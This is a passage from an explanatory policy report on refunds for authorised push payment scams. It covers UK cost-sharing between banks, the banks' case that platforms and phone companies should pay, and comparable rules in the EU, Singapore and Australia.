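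### Dividing £12,000, and £100,000

The excess has a small, deliberate effect on how the two banks share the cost. If Ruth's bank charges the full £100, it refunds £11,900 and each bank bears £5,950. If it waives the excess, Ruth gets the full £12,000, but the student's bank still pays £5,950 and Ruth's bank pays the remaining £6,050. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Requirement 1 (July 2024)* (2024) allows the receiving firm to deduct half of the maximum excess even when the victim's bank waives it. If Ruth is vulnerable, her bank cannot charge the excess, and the two banks split the full £12,000.

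If the false bank employee had instead persuaded her to move £100,000, the cap would limit her refund. The bank would subtract any claim excess from £85,000, not from the full loss.

| Loss and treatment | Ruth receives | Her bank bears | The student's bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12,000, excess charged | £11,900 | £5,950 | £5,950 |
| £12,000, excess waived | £12,000 | £6,050 | £5,950 |
| £12,000, Ruth is vulnerable | £12,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
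| £100,000, excess charged | £84,900 | £42,450 | £42,450 |
| £100,000, excess waived | £85,000 | £42,550 | £42,450 |
| £100,000, Ruth is vulnerable | £85,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 |
| £100,000, her bank refunds everything by choice | £100,000 | £57,550 | £42,450 |

Even a vulnerable customer who is tricked into sending £100,000 loses £15,000 of it unless her bank volunteers to pay more than it must, and the bank would have to fund the extra alone. She could not avoid the cap by dividing the loss into several claims, because it applies to the total of linked claims. The cap means that it still matters whether the customer consented to the payment. If a thief had taken the £100,000 without her permission, her bank would normally owe her all of it.

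Money recovered after a refund goes to the banks first. If the student's bank traced £20,000 after Ruth had received £84,900, each bank would take £10,000. Ruth, still £15,100 short, would get nothing until both banks had recovered everything they had paid. If the £20,000 were traced before her bank had refunded her, it would go to her.

Ruth could complain about the missing £15,100 to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms according to what is fair and reasonable. Hogan Lovells' *APP fraud*, a law firm's note on the cap, explains that the regulator set it at £415,000 to match the ombudsman's own limit, which had since risen to £430,000. The cap limits what the refund rule requires but does not seem to limit the ombudsman. In principle, the ombudsman could therefore tell Ruth's bank to pay the rest, most plausibly if the bank had missed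 clear signs of fraud, but there is no guarantee that this would happen.

The student's bank would not have to contribute to such an award. A receiving firm owes nothing towards payments the sending firm makes after closing a claim, even if the sending firm was wrong to reject it. So if Ruth's bank turns her down and then loses before the ombudsman, it pays her whole refund itself. This is a useful incentive to decide claims correctly the first time, but it works only if refused customers complain.

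### Who gets refunded

Official sources give three refund rates, and the highest is nearly one and a half times the lowest. They differ mainly in which losses they count.

Frontier Economics calculated that firms refunded 65% of all confirmed APP scam losses after the rule began, up from 54% before. Those losses include most of the crypto and own-account cases that the rule excludes, as well as claims that firms refused because the victim had not been cautious enough. The share was nearly the same in UK Finance's figures for 2025, with £320m returned to personal customers out of £500m lost.

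The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports on its dashboard that firms refunded £316m in the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses in claims they accepted as eligible. Firms accepted about 301,500 of 438,300 claims, so the 88% figure excludes nearly a third of claims. It is below 100% partly because the eligible losses include the excess and any money above the cap.

The third rate, 97%, comes from the Payment Systems Regulator's press release on the evaluation. The regulator describes it as the rate for claims "in-scope of the policy" but gives no formula, so it is hard to interpret. It may leave out the excess and sums above the cap, which firms don't have to pay.

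Victims whose banks have accepted their claims can expect to get nearly all of their money back, up to the cap. The 65% rate is more useful for a victim who doesn't yet know whether her claim will be accepted. It is also the best guide to what the rule changed, because Frontier Economics calculated it in a comparable way for both periods. But it overstates how well victims as a whole are protected, since it leaves out unreported losses, and about half of the victims surveyed by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025) had not tried to get a refund.

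Firms at least resolve most claims quickly. They closed 82% within five business days and 98% within 35, counting both refunds and rejections.

The differences between firms are much larger than the change over time. Firms that had signed the old voluntary code (or, like TSB, had their own guarantee) refunded between 48% and 94% of confirmed losses. The other firms refunded between 21% and 45%, even though several of them had raised their rates by 17 to 27 percentage points.

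A low rate does not prove that a firm is breaking the rule. If many of its customers lose money through crypto exchanges, it can refuse a large share of losses quite properly. Some firms also had trouble recording their refunds, and Frontier Economics treats the range as somewhat illustrative for that reason. But firms also make different decisions about similar customers, and not only when they apply the caution test:

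- They classed the victim as vulnerable in anything from 2% to 38% of claims.
- Firms outside the old code charged the excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% among code firms.
- Code firms voluntarily refunded 37% of the value of claims above the cap, but some firms paid almost all of it and others none.

Complaints to the ombudsman suggest that bookkeeping does not fully explain the differences between firms. Complaints amounted to about 1% to 2% of claims at most firms, but between 4% and 13% at four firms outside the old code. Rocio Concha of Which?, quoted by Ramsey, said that no victim "should face a different outcome simply because they use a different bank". Compulsory refunds have raised the minimum, but outcomes still differ between banks. The vulnerability assessment probably deserves the most attention, because it determines whether a bank can use the caution test. It is also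 hard to see how the true share of vulnerable victims could be 2% at one firm and 38% at another.

### What the regulator plans to change

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) responded to the evaluation with a timetable for changes: a formal consultation in December 2026, decisions in May 2027 and new requirements within six months after that. As of early December, it does not appear to have published the consultation.

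The planned topics include claims that firms cannot resolve in 35 business days, and how to treat "returns" that an investment scammer pays a victim to keep them interested. The regulator is also considering clearer guidance on the caution test, disputes with sellers and transfers between a person's own accounts. It intended to discuss the 13-month limit, and whether to act on it, with firms and consumer groups over the summer. Better guidance could make refusals more consistent, but the published plan does not propose raising the cap or covering international payments, so a victim who lost £100,000 or sent £12,000 abroad would be no better off.

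The regulator also plans to publish a report on the platforms and services that scammers used most in 2024 and 2025, and to consult on collecting this information every year. Payment firms would have to supply the data. The platforms named in the report would still not have to contribute to refunds.

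## The view that online platforms and phone companies should share the cost: the British dispute

Ruth's bank and the student's bank each pay £5,950 towards her refund. The phone company that connected the scammer's call and the messaging platform that delivered his chatbot's messages pay nothing. British banks think this is unfair and want technology and phone companies to pay some of the cost of scams.

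### What the banks want

UK Finance accepts that refunds have helped victims. But it objects that banks are the only companies that must refund customers, while other sectors "continue to profit from fraudulent activity on their platforms". It calls this "a clear asymmetry of liability". It also says refunds don't stop the fraud, because organised criminals still keep the money.

Banks also complain that they see scams too late. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) says that criminals have often been in contact with victims for a long time, on social media or elsewhere, before a bank has any chance of spotting the scam, and that this contact is "invisible to our sector".

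The losses for 2025 give this argument some support. In some scams, such as bank impersonation and false invoices, the victim means to pay someone legitimate and the criminal diverts the money. These scams caused over half of APP losses in 2020 but just under a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the victim pays the person she intended to pay, who turns out to be a fake seller, investment adviser or lover. Losses from these rose by 35% in 2025, to £437m, although part of the rise comes from scams that began in earlier years. UK Finance explains that name checks and warnings can interrupt a diverted payment, but a customer who trusts the recipient will probably go ahead anyway.

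UK Finance wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose tougher duties on platforms with high-risk advertising, and the toughest on the largest platforms. It wants the government to make online marketplaces verify sellers and provide secure payment, so that buyers don't have to send bank transfers to strangers. It also wants technology and telecoms firms to "contribute financially".

This last demand is narrower than the complaint behind it. UK Finance wants the money to support fraud prevention, which would not give Ruth's bank any right to recover part of her refund from the messaging platform. The British debate often runs together four obligations that would work quite differently:

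| Obligation | When the company pays | Who gets the money | Effect on Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent scams | All the time, through spending on its own checks | Its own staff and suppliers | The scam may never reach her |
| Fine | When a regulator finds that it broke a duty | The state | None directly |
| Levy | Regularly, because of the business it is in | A fund for policing or prevention | None directly |
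| Duty to compensate | When a victim loses money in a scam that the duty covers | The victim, or a bank that has refunded her | At most, she recovers the £100 excess |

The last row shows how much the UK refund rule has changed the argument. Ruth already has £11,900 back, so a duty to compensate would mostly give her bank a right to recover money from another firm. The duty would matter far more to a victim who sent her savings abroad and has no right to a refund from her bank.

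### Where scams begin

The banks' main evidence is a set of figures on where APP scams start. UK Finance publishes them for each year from 2022, and Business Quarter reports those for the first half of 2026. Each cell below gives the share of cases, then the share of losses.

| Where the scam began | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 78% / 36% | 76% / 30% | 70% / 29% | 66% / 32% | 58% / 33% |
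| Telecoms | 18% / 45% | 16% / 43% | 16% / 36% | 17% / 28% | 16% / 33% |
| Email, other or unknown | 4% / 19% | 8% / 27% | 14% / 35% | 17% / 39% | 26% / 34% |

Online platforms appear responsible for most APP scams when measured by number of cases, but no more responsible than phone companies when measured by money lost, at least in the first half of 2026. The difference comes mainly from purchase scams, which made up 71% of APP cases in 2025 but caused an average loss of only £671. Scams that begin by phone are rarer but cause larger losses, and many of them are impersonation scams. If the 2025 shares hold for all APP scams, the average loss was about £1,100 for cases that began online and about £3,800 for cases that began by phone or text.

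If the two industries had to share a bill, dividing it by the number of cases in the first half of 2026 would charge online platforms more than three and a half times as much as phone companies, while dividing it by losses would charge them the same. Losses are the better measure for sharing the cost of refunds, since a bank that refunds Ruth's £12,000 pays as much as it would for about eighteen average purchase scams. The number of cases matters more for deciding where to put staff who take down false listings.

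Neither measure is very precise. The figures cover only closed cases and record where victims think the scam began, which victims don't always know. They come from a system that payment firms use to alert each other to fraud. UK Finance, which publishes the figures, cannot see individual cases and does not check the entries, although it says they fit other industry data. It warns that the figures "cannot be considered definitive". It also represents the banks, which would gain if other industries paid more.

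Cases with no known origin also rose from 4% of losses in 2022 to 24% in 2025, which may make the fall in the telecoms share look larger than it was. Without those cases, telecoms' share of losses still fell from about 47% to 37%.

Ruth's case shows why recording a single origin for each scam can be misleading. The scammer copied Amy's voice from an online video, rang Ruth on a mobile network and continued on a messaging app. Ruth would probably tell her bank that it began with a phone call, and the case would count towards the telecoms share. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) uses different categories from UK Finance. For 2023, it attributes 53% of reported APP cases to social media, messaging and call platforms, 13% to auction and listing sites and 12% to telecoms, while UK Finance put telecoms at 16%.

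### What platforms earn from scam adverts

The banks' claim that platforms profit from fraud gained support in November 2025, when Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024, Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16bn, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It separately estimated that it earned about $7bn a year from adverts with clear signs of fraud. Reuters also reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its systems calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices. The higher prices were meant to discourage these advertisers, but also brought in more money for each advert they still bought.

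Meta replied the documents gave a selective picture. It called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying the estimate had counted many legitimate adverts, but did not give Reuters a corrected figure. Meta also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in 18 months, and that it had removed over 134 million scam adverts in 2025.

Even if the $16bn estimate was far too high, these documents are better evidence of a conflict of interest than of what Meta owes British victims. The estimate covered adverts worldwide, including some for banned products that may have had nothing to do with payment scams. It also measured what advertisers paid Meta, whereas a refund depends on what victims paid criminals. But a company has a weak claim to be a bystander when it earns money from adverts it has already judged suspicious.

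This argument does not apply easily to Ruth's case. She never saw an advert, and the messaging platform probably earned nothing from the scammer's account. The scammer's phone company sold him a connection on the same terms as any other customer. A rule that charged companies for profiting from fraud would cover a platform that carried a false investment advert, but it might well exclude the companies that carried the call and messages in an impersonation scam.

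The consumer group Which? agrees with the banks on this, even though it campaigned for the refund rule that the banks now consider one-sided. Responding to the banks' 2026 report, Rocio Concha of Which? said that companies like Meta let fraudsters "run rampant on their platforms while consumers pay for their complacency". Which? and UK Finance had written jointly to the government the year before.

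Which? gives more weight than the banks do to victims the rule doesn't cover. Concha pointed to the rise in scam payments sent abroad and between accounts at the same bank. In a September 2026 article for Which?, *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms*, Cavaglieri similarly warns that many victims of social media scams don't qualify for a refund. Making platforms reimburse the banks wouldn't help these people unless the new duty also covered their losses.

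### The case against making platforms and phone companies pay

Technology and phone companies object that where a scam began does not show who was at fault. The phone company in Ruth's case connected a two-minute call, whose length and number may have been no different from those of a real daughter's call. If the company followed every rule and still could not have recognised the scam, it is hard to see what it did wrong.

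But the UK rule also makes banks pay whether or not they were at fault. Someone who thinks liability should depend on fault has to object to the banks' share as well, which is closer to the Irish position. Someone who accepts the banks' share needs another reason to exempt platforms and phone companies, such as evidence that they can do less than banks to prevent scams. That reason may be good for a phone company that carried one ordinary call, but it is weaker for a platform that accepted payment for an advert and could have checked the advertiser first.

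Platforms also point out that they cannot see the payment. A marketplace may not know that a buyer has left the site to send a bank transfer, and a social network cannot know that a user has lost her savings unless somebody reports it. Banks see the payment but not the activity on the platform that led to it, so each industry can truthfully say that the other holds the information it lacks.

Sharing information seems to help. UK Finance worked with a major platform to test whether shared intelligence could improve the screening of adverts, and reports that detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. It doesn't name the platform or say how many fraudulent adverts the platform was catching before, so the rise could have been from 10 in every 100 to 13, or from 60 to 78. We also can't tell from a rise in detection how much money the trial saved.

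Both sides can use this result. It shows that a major platform was missing fraudulent adverts it could have found, as the banks allege, but that it needed outside information to find them, which supports the claim that platforms cannot solve the problem alone. The case for a duty to share information is therefore stronger than the case for charging platforms for every scam they missed without it. The Home Office acknowledges that legal uncertainty still hinders this sharing, even though a 2025 Act recognised crime prevention as a lawful basis for it.

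Encryption is a more serious obstacle for some services. If the messaging app encrypts its messages, it could not have read what the chatbot wrote to Ruth, but it could still have noticed the suspicious new account. Phone companies have a similar difficulty. The Home Office is working on ways to detect synthetic audio, but to catch Ruth's call with such a tool, a network would have to analyse private conversations, most of them innocent.

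The encryption argument does not apply to adverts or marketplace listings, which a platform can read before or after it publishes them. UK Finance's "online" category does not separate adverts and listings from private messages, so it does not show how much of the 33% of losses encryption might excuse. Encryption probably excuses only a minority of cases, because most cases are purchase scams, which usually start with a listing or post that other users can see.

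The companies also say they already spend heavily on prevention. According to the Home Office, phone companies' firewalls have blocked more than a billion fraudulent texts since 2022. Phone companies also helped the police dismantle iSpoof, a service that let criminals display false phone numbers. Large platforms signed an Online Fraud Charter in 2023 and have since shared more data. The Home Office welcomes this progress but calls it "uneven" and finds significant weaknesses on some platforms. UK Finance likewise says voluntary measures have had inconsistent results.

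The figure of a billion blocked texts does not show how many got through. Counts of removed adverts have a similar problem, because a platform that attracts more scammers can remove more adverts and still expose its users to greater danger. In any case, spending on prevention did not exempt banks from refunds. They stopped £1.68bn of unauthorised fraud in 2025 and still had to refund most of what they missed.

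The last objection is that a bank has less to gain from stopping a scam if somebody else pays part of the refund. If a platform had to pay a third of Ruth's £11,900, each bank's share would fall from £5,950 to about £3,970, and so would the amount the bank saved by preventing a similar scam.

This is a sensible warning about how to design a shared scheme, but it is a weak reason to leave platforms out. It assumes that companies take more care when they bear more of the loss. If that is true of banks, it should also be true of platforms, which currently bear none of it. Sharing the cost would reduce fraud overall if the platforms' extra care prevented more fraud than the banks' reduced effort let through, but Britain has no experience of such a scheme to show whether it would. UK Finance is asking for money for prevention, which would avoid the problem because the banks' share of each refund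 would stay the same.

### What the government has chosen instead

The government has so far preferred to impose duties to prevent fraud, with the threat of fines, rather than make companies share the cost of refunds. Its Fraud Strategy of March 2026 commits over £250m between 2026 and 2029 and keeps compulsory refunds by payment firms. One of its case studies describes a woman who paid £10,000 to rent a property that a criminal had advertised on social media. Her bank refunded everything except the £100 excess, and the refund rule required nothing of the social media company.

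The strongest duties on platforms come from the Online Safety Act. Since March 2025, platforms within its scope have had to prevent, minimise and remove fraudulent content that users post. A separate duty will require the large services that Ofcom designates to have proportionate systems to stop people encountering fraudulent paid adverts. The Home Office said in March that Ofcom aimed to consult on the details around summer 2026 and that it expected the duty to take effect in 2027. By then, payment firms will have been refunding victims under the compulsory rule for more than two years.

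Ofcom can fine a company that breaks these duties up to £18m or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to make other companies, such as payment or advertising providers, withdraw their services from the offender. For the largest companies, the maximum fine is much larger than the sums at stake in refunds. A company with qualifying revenue of £100bn could be fined up to £10bn, whereas all the British APP scams that began online in 2025 cost roughly £184m.

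The maximum fine is a poor guide to how strongly the threat of a fine will influence a platform, though. The duties require proportionate systems, so a company can comply even if some scams get through, and Ofcom can fine it only after investigating and establishing a breach. A duty to compensate victims would cost a platform far less in any one case, but the platform would have to pay every time. The threat of a fine could influence platforms more than having to share refunds if Ofcom enforces the duties vigorously, but they may treat the risk as remote if it rarely acts.

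The advertising duty also has a large gap because the Act largely excludes the automated auctions through which many adverts reach websites. In these auctions, several companies pass adverts along with few checks. The Home Office and the culture department have set up a partnership with the advertising industry to make the system more transparent. The partnership will report to ministers in early 2027, and the government says it will legislate before the next election if the partnership does not achieve enough. The government has made a weaker commitment in response to UK Finance's demand for compulsory seller checks. Ministers will monitor online marketplaces and act if they judge that further measures are needed.

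Phone companies are subject to regulation and have also made promises. In November 2025, leading firms signed a second Telecommunications Fraud Charter, which covers shared intelligence, network upgrades, AI tools and support for victims. The government announced then that, within about a year, the main mobile networks would stop foreign call centres from displaying false UK numbers. The Home Office is due to report to Parliament on the charter every six months until the end of 2027. Both the Home Office and Ofcom have threatened further action if progress is too slow.

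Blocking calls from abroad that show false numbers could help Ruth in the version with the bank employee, where the call appears to come from her bank, but only if the scammer called from another country. It would not help in the version with her daughter, where the scammer calls from a real mobile number that Ruth has never seen.

Other plans are more relevant to that call. The Home Office promised a call for evidence in 2026 on how easily people can get UK numbers with minimal identity checks, and is considering a central record of who holds each number. It also wants a national traceback scheme by early 2028, which would let investigators follow a fraudulent call or text through several networks to its source. If the scammer had needed to prove his identity to get his number, he might have been easier to catch, or might not have risked the call. But tracing him would not bring back Ruth's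 £12,000, and the plans give neither her nor her bank a claim against the phone company.

### The Fisher levy

The most direct official proposal to charge the other industries comes from Jonathan Fisher KC, a barrister whom the government commissioned to review fraud law. His report, *Fraud in the Digital Age*, came out on 14 July 2026. It recommends an anti-fraud levy on social media platforms, other online services and communications providers that may carry fraudulent activity, according to *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Ofcom would run the levy, and the money would pay for enforcement and better prevention.

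The levy would therefore give UK Finance much of the financial contribution it wants, but it would not reduce the refund bill unless it also reduced fraud. Fisher proposes a sunset clause, under which the government could lower or end the levy if the companies measurably improved. This would give the industry as a whole a reason to do better, but an individual platform might still leave the expensive work to its competitors unless the amount it owed depended on its own record.

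Fisher also wants a new criminal offence for online platforms that fail to prevent fraud by their users. Large organisations can already commit an offence of failing to prevent fraud, but only when an employee, agent or other associated person commits the fraud for the organisation's benefit. The new offence would go much further, because scammers who use a platform such as Facebook do not work for the company that runs it. Simmons & Simmons suggest that the government may consider the new offence unnecessary, given the penalties in the Online Safety Act.

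The law firm expects political trouble over the levy too. The companies that would pay most are American, and the US government supports them in resisting foreign restrictions on their business. Many may also have to pay a separate charge, already being challenged in court, to fund Ofcom's online safety work. These are reasons to doubt that the levy will happen, but they don't affect whether it would be fair or effective.

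The government already had Fisher's report when it published its strategy in March. In the strategy, it promised to "carefully consider" his findings and recommendations but did not commit to a levy.

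## How the EU, Singapore, Australia and others divide the loss

Unlike Britain, Singapore can already make a phone company pay for some scams, and new laws in the EU and Australia will let banks or victims recover money from some platforms. But each law covers different scams. In the EU, Ruth's chances of getting her money back would depend mainly on whom the scammer pretended to be. In Singapore they would depend mainly on who made the transfer, and in Australia on whether a company had broken a duty.

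### The EU refund for fake bank calls

The EU Payment Services Regulation is close to becoming law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal in November 2025. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026). Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

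Article 59 of the European Parliament's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026) gives a right to a refund to a consumer who approved a payment because a fraudster posed as her payment firm and used "communication channels attributed to" that firm. She gets the full amount back, with no cap or excess, if she reports the fraud to the police and tells the firm without undue delay after discovering it. The firm then has 15 business days to refund her or justify its refusal. To refuse, it must prove that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

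Ruth would probably qualify in the version with the false bank employee, because her bank's number appeared on her phone. Her claim would be much weaker if the caller had used an unfamiliar number and only said that he worked for her bank, since the right depends on how the caller contacted her as well as what he said. Her bank could still accuse her of gross negligence. The regulation's preamble suggests considering how new and complex the fraud was, and whether the bank gave a clear, specific warning. A cloned voice and a false number would support Ruth's case that the fraud was new and complex, and the general warning in her app would do little to help the bank.

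Ruth gets nothing under Article 59 if the scammer poses as her daughter. The Portugal Brief points out that the article also doesn't cover scammers who pose as police officers, couriers or investment advisers. It also reports that Portuguese police had just warned that takeovers of WhatsApp accounts had nearly tripled since September. Criminals use these accounts to ask the victims' families for money, a scam that Article 59 doesn't cover.

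The preamble explains why the legislators limited refunds to scams in which criminals impersonate payment firms. The legislators thought that refunding every fraud would be "disproportionate and financially very costly" and might make customers less vigilant. But they accepted that manipulation blurs the line between authorised and unauthorised payments, and that payment firms have more means than consumers to stop criminals from imitating their phone numbers and websites. They treated bank impersonation differently because it damages trust in banks and electronic payments.

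That is a fair reason to make banks protect their own names, but it doesn't show that Ruth was more careless when she believed her daughter than when she believed her bank, or that a refund would tempt her to take more risks in one case than the other. The boundary makes more sense as a limit on what banks must pay than as a judgment about which victims could have protected themselves.

Member states may offer more generous refunds, but it is unclear how far they can go. Article 107 lets them give customers better rights for authorised transfers "as referred to in" Article 59 and in the rule on failed name checks. A government could read this as permission to cover scams in which someone poses as a relative, while a bank could argue that it allows only better terms for victims of scammers posing as their bank. The European Commission must report on whether the refund right covers enough situations,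 but not until seven years after the regulation enters into force.

### When an EU bank pays for missing a scam

Ruth could still recover her money in the daughter version if one of the banks mishandled the payment. Three further rules apply whoever the scammer pretended to be:

- Both banks must monitor the payment for fraud, Ruth's bank before sending it and the student's bank before making the money available. If Ruth's bank cannot show her that both did so, it must refund her.
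- Ruth's bank must suspend the payment if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. If it has such reasons and lets the payment through, Ruth bears no loss.
- The student's bank must return the money if its reasons for suspicion are "clear and incontrovertible". If it fails to, Ruth again bears no loss.

The banks bear the burden of proof, and a customer loses her claim only if she acted fraudulently. These rules therefore protect careless customers more than Article 59 does, under which a grossly negligent customer can lose her refund.

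They would probably not help Ruth if both banks had run ordinary checks. Under the regulation, an unusual payment is not in itself enough to justify suspicion. Ruth's transfer was unusual for both banks, but perhaps not otherwise suspicious. The strongest sign of fraud came when the money left the student's account, after his bank had already made it available to him. His bank would also have to monitor those outgoing payments, but the law protects the payer, who in that case is the student.

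The regulation leaves some doubt about how good the monitoring has to be. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a press release from November 2025, said that firms without "appropriate fraud prevention mechanisms" would cover their customers' losses. The agreed text makes a firm liable if it does not carry out the monitoring, and lists factors it must take into account, including the amount and known fraud scenarios. A bank that considered all of these and still missed the scam could argue that it had complied.

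If courts accept that argument, the rule will mostly apply to banks that ran no check or kept no record of one. A better detection system could then expose a bank to more claims, because the bank would have to act on more suspicions. If courts instead require monitoring that works reasonably well, the rule could protect many victims whom Article 59 leaves out.

The regulation might also have stopped Ruth's payment. Banks will have to let customers set spending limits and, by default, wait four hours before applying an increase requested remotely. Suppose Ruth had a limit of £5,000 and, at five past three, asked her bank to raise it. The new limit would have taken effect at five past seven, 35 minutes after the real Amy rang. But customers can opt out of the delay, and it doesn't help anyone who never set a low limit.

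For unauthorised fraud, the new regulation is less generous than current law in one respect. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman who entered her login details on a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. Her bank accused her of gross negligence and refused a refund. In October 2026 the court ruled that a bank must refund such a payment immediately and may try to recover the money from the customer afterwards. The bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer herself of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

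The new regulation will let a bank that reasonably suspects gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days before it decides. Customers who hand over their passwords may therefore wait longer than they do now. EU law will still treat them differently from customers who send money to a fake bank, but the difference will be smaller because the latter will gain a new right.

### What EU platforms and phone companies owe

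In the fake bank version, Ruth's bank would initially bear the whole £12,000 refund. It could recover money from the student's bank only if that bank was responsible for the liability. Under the British rule, by contrast, the receiving firm pays half regardless of fault.

Online platforms that host users' content may also have to compensate banks under Article 78 of the regulation. Under existing EU law, these platforms can lose their legal protection if they know about illegal content and fail to remove it quickly. If that content leads to a payment that a bank must refund, the platform will have to reimburse the bank.

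Suppose a criminal sets up a false page for Ruth's bank on a social network. The first victim's bank reports the page, but the network leaves it up. A week later the page deceives another customer, whose bank refunds her under Article 59 and can then recover the money from the network. The regulation helps her bank support its claim, because banks must report fraudulent content to hosting services and share those reports with other banks. The first victim's bank could not recover its money unless the network already knew about the page.

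This right covers much less than the British banks' complaint about platforms. It applies only to refunds for payments the victim did not authorise and for scams in which the fraudster posed as a payment firm. If a victim approves a payment in an investment scam, the platform will owe the bank nothing under Article 78. The bank will owe the victim no refund under Article 59 either, so the victim bears the loss even if several people had reported the advert. To try to prevent such adverts, the regulation will require the largest platforms and search engines to ask advertisers of financial services for proof of authorisation and refuse those who provide none.

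Ruth's bank has no obvious claim against a platform in either version of her case. The scammer copied the employee's voice from a promotional video that was legal. The later messages came through a private messaging app, and the regulation treats private communication separately from hosting.

Phone companies will have duties to prevent fraud but no specific duty to compensate anyone. They and messaging apps must take appropriate measures to stop criminals from using their services for impersonation fraud, including calls that display false numbers. They must also set up channels for sharing information with payment firms and warn their users about new scams. The wording seems broad enough to cover a scammer who imitates a relative, so the phone company may have to act against the caller who poses as Amy, even though Ruth has no right to a refund if it fails.

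The preamble rules out general monitoring of what people say or write, so this does not require listening for cloned voices. The Commission must review the duties of platforms and phone companies five years after the regulation enters into force, and may then propose stronger ones.

The regulation does not apply yet, so there are no results to judge. Once it does, payment firms will have to report how many frauds they refund, how many refunds they refuse and why. Those figures should show whether banks routinely use gross negligence as an excuse to refuse refunds. It is hard to predict how much of customers' losses the regulation will shift to payment firms, because most of those losses may come from scams that Article 59 does not cover.

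### Singapore: the bank first, then the phone company

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024 (Allen & Gledhill, 2024). It grew out of a wave of phishing, in which criminals use false messages and websites to collect people's login details. About 800 customers of the bank OCBC lost S$13.7m, about S$17,000 each (Mothership, *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams*, 2023). When the regulators proposed the framework, they said they knew of no other jurisdiction whose scam refund rules included phone companies (Malay Mail, 2023).

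The framework places the whole loss on one party, chosen in a fixed order that the regulators call a "waterfall". According to a chart from IMDA, the media and telecoms regulator, the bank first assesses whether it has fulfilled its duties, such as notifying the customer of outgoing payments. If it has broken any of them, it should pay. Otherwise, the phone company assesses whether it has fulfilled its own duties, which include filtering text messages for scams, and should pay if it has broken any. If both have fulfilled their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

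Suppose Ruth receives a text in her bank's name, follows a link to a false website and types in her login details, which the scammer uses to take £12,000. Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, her bank bears the full loss if it sent her no notification of the payment, even if the phone company also failed to filter the text. If the bank met its duties but the phone company had no filter, the phone company bears the full loss. If both complied, Ruth bears it. WongPartnership's *Proposed enhancements to the E-Payments User Protection Guidelines and Shared Responsibility Framework*, a law firm's note on the proposal, adds that the phone company can be liable only if the scammer used SMS.

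Neither of Ruth's actual cases falls under the Shared Responsibility Framework, which IMDA's *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023) describes as dealing with "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams". In both versions, Ruth approved the payment herself, and the scammer deceived her by voice call instead of sending her to a false website. The framework also covers criminals who imitate businesses and public bodies, not relatives, which excludes the version in which he posed as her daughter using a cloned voice.

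Some bank terms could give customers the opposite impression. MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework* refers to losses from "seemingly authorised" transactions, meaning payments that look genuine to the bank because a thief has used the customer's login details. Ruth made her payment herself, so it was actually authorised.

After the consultation, the regulators added real-time fraud monitoring to the banks' duties. Banks had a six-month grace period to introduce it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Shared Responsibility Framework for identifying scams*. The phone companies' duties are easier to satisfy. Once a phone company has a working filter, it will probably owe nothing for a scam text that gets through. The framework therefore gives phone companies a strong reason to install the required safeguards but a weaker reason to do more.

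Customers who reach the end of the waterfall can still go to court or arbitration, according to A&O Shearman's *Combatting payment account fraud*. They face much the same difficulty in proving fault as Irish victims do.

The framework pays nothing to victims who approve a payment themselves, and Singapore seems to have left this unchanged when it later strengthened its scam laws. In September 2026 its parliament passed a law that lets police order banks and phone companies to share information and disable scam accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). During the debate, member of parliament Victor Lye warned that scams in which victims make the transfer themselves had risen in recent months, as CNA's *Victor Lye on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) records.

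It is difficult to tell what the framework has achieved. There appear to be no public figures on how many victims have received a payout or how often a phone company has had to pay one. In October 2024, before the framework began, IMDA credited a register of text senders and the anti-scam filter with blocking over 20 million texts since 2023, in an announcement carried by Mondo Visione. Because of that timing, the figure cannot measure the effect of liability.

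### Australia: compensation when a company breaks its duties

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers a much wider range of scams, regardless of whom the scammer impersonates or whether the victim approves the payment. But victims have no general right to a refund, and their claims depend on showing that a company failed to do what the framework required.

Australia's Parliament passed the law in February 2025. It requires banks, phone companies and certain digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, among other duties. The Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025) proposed that the first platforms covered be social media, search engines and instant messaging. GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, an analysis by an international anti-scam alliance, notes that this list leaves out dating apps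 and online marketplaces. The omissions are odd, because scammers can naturally look there for victims of romance and purchase scams.

A customer who loses money can first complain to the company. If she is unhappy with its answer, she can go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which will handle complaints against all three industries, so she may not have to pursue her bank, phone company and messaging platform through separate bodies. The law sets no fixed percentage for each industry, so how the loss is divided will depend on which companies broke their duties and how AFCA judges their part in it.

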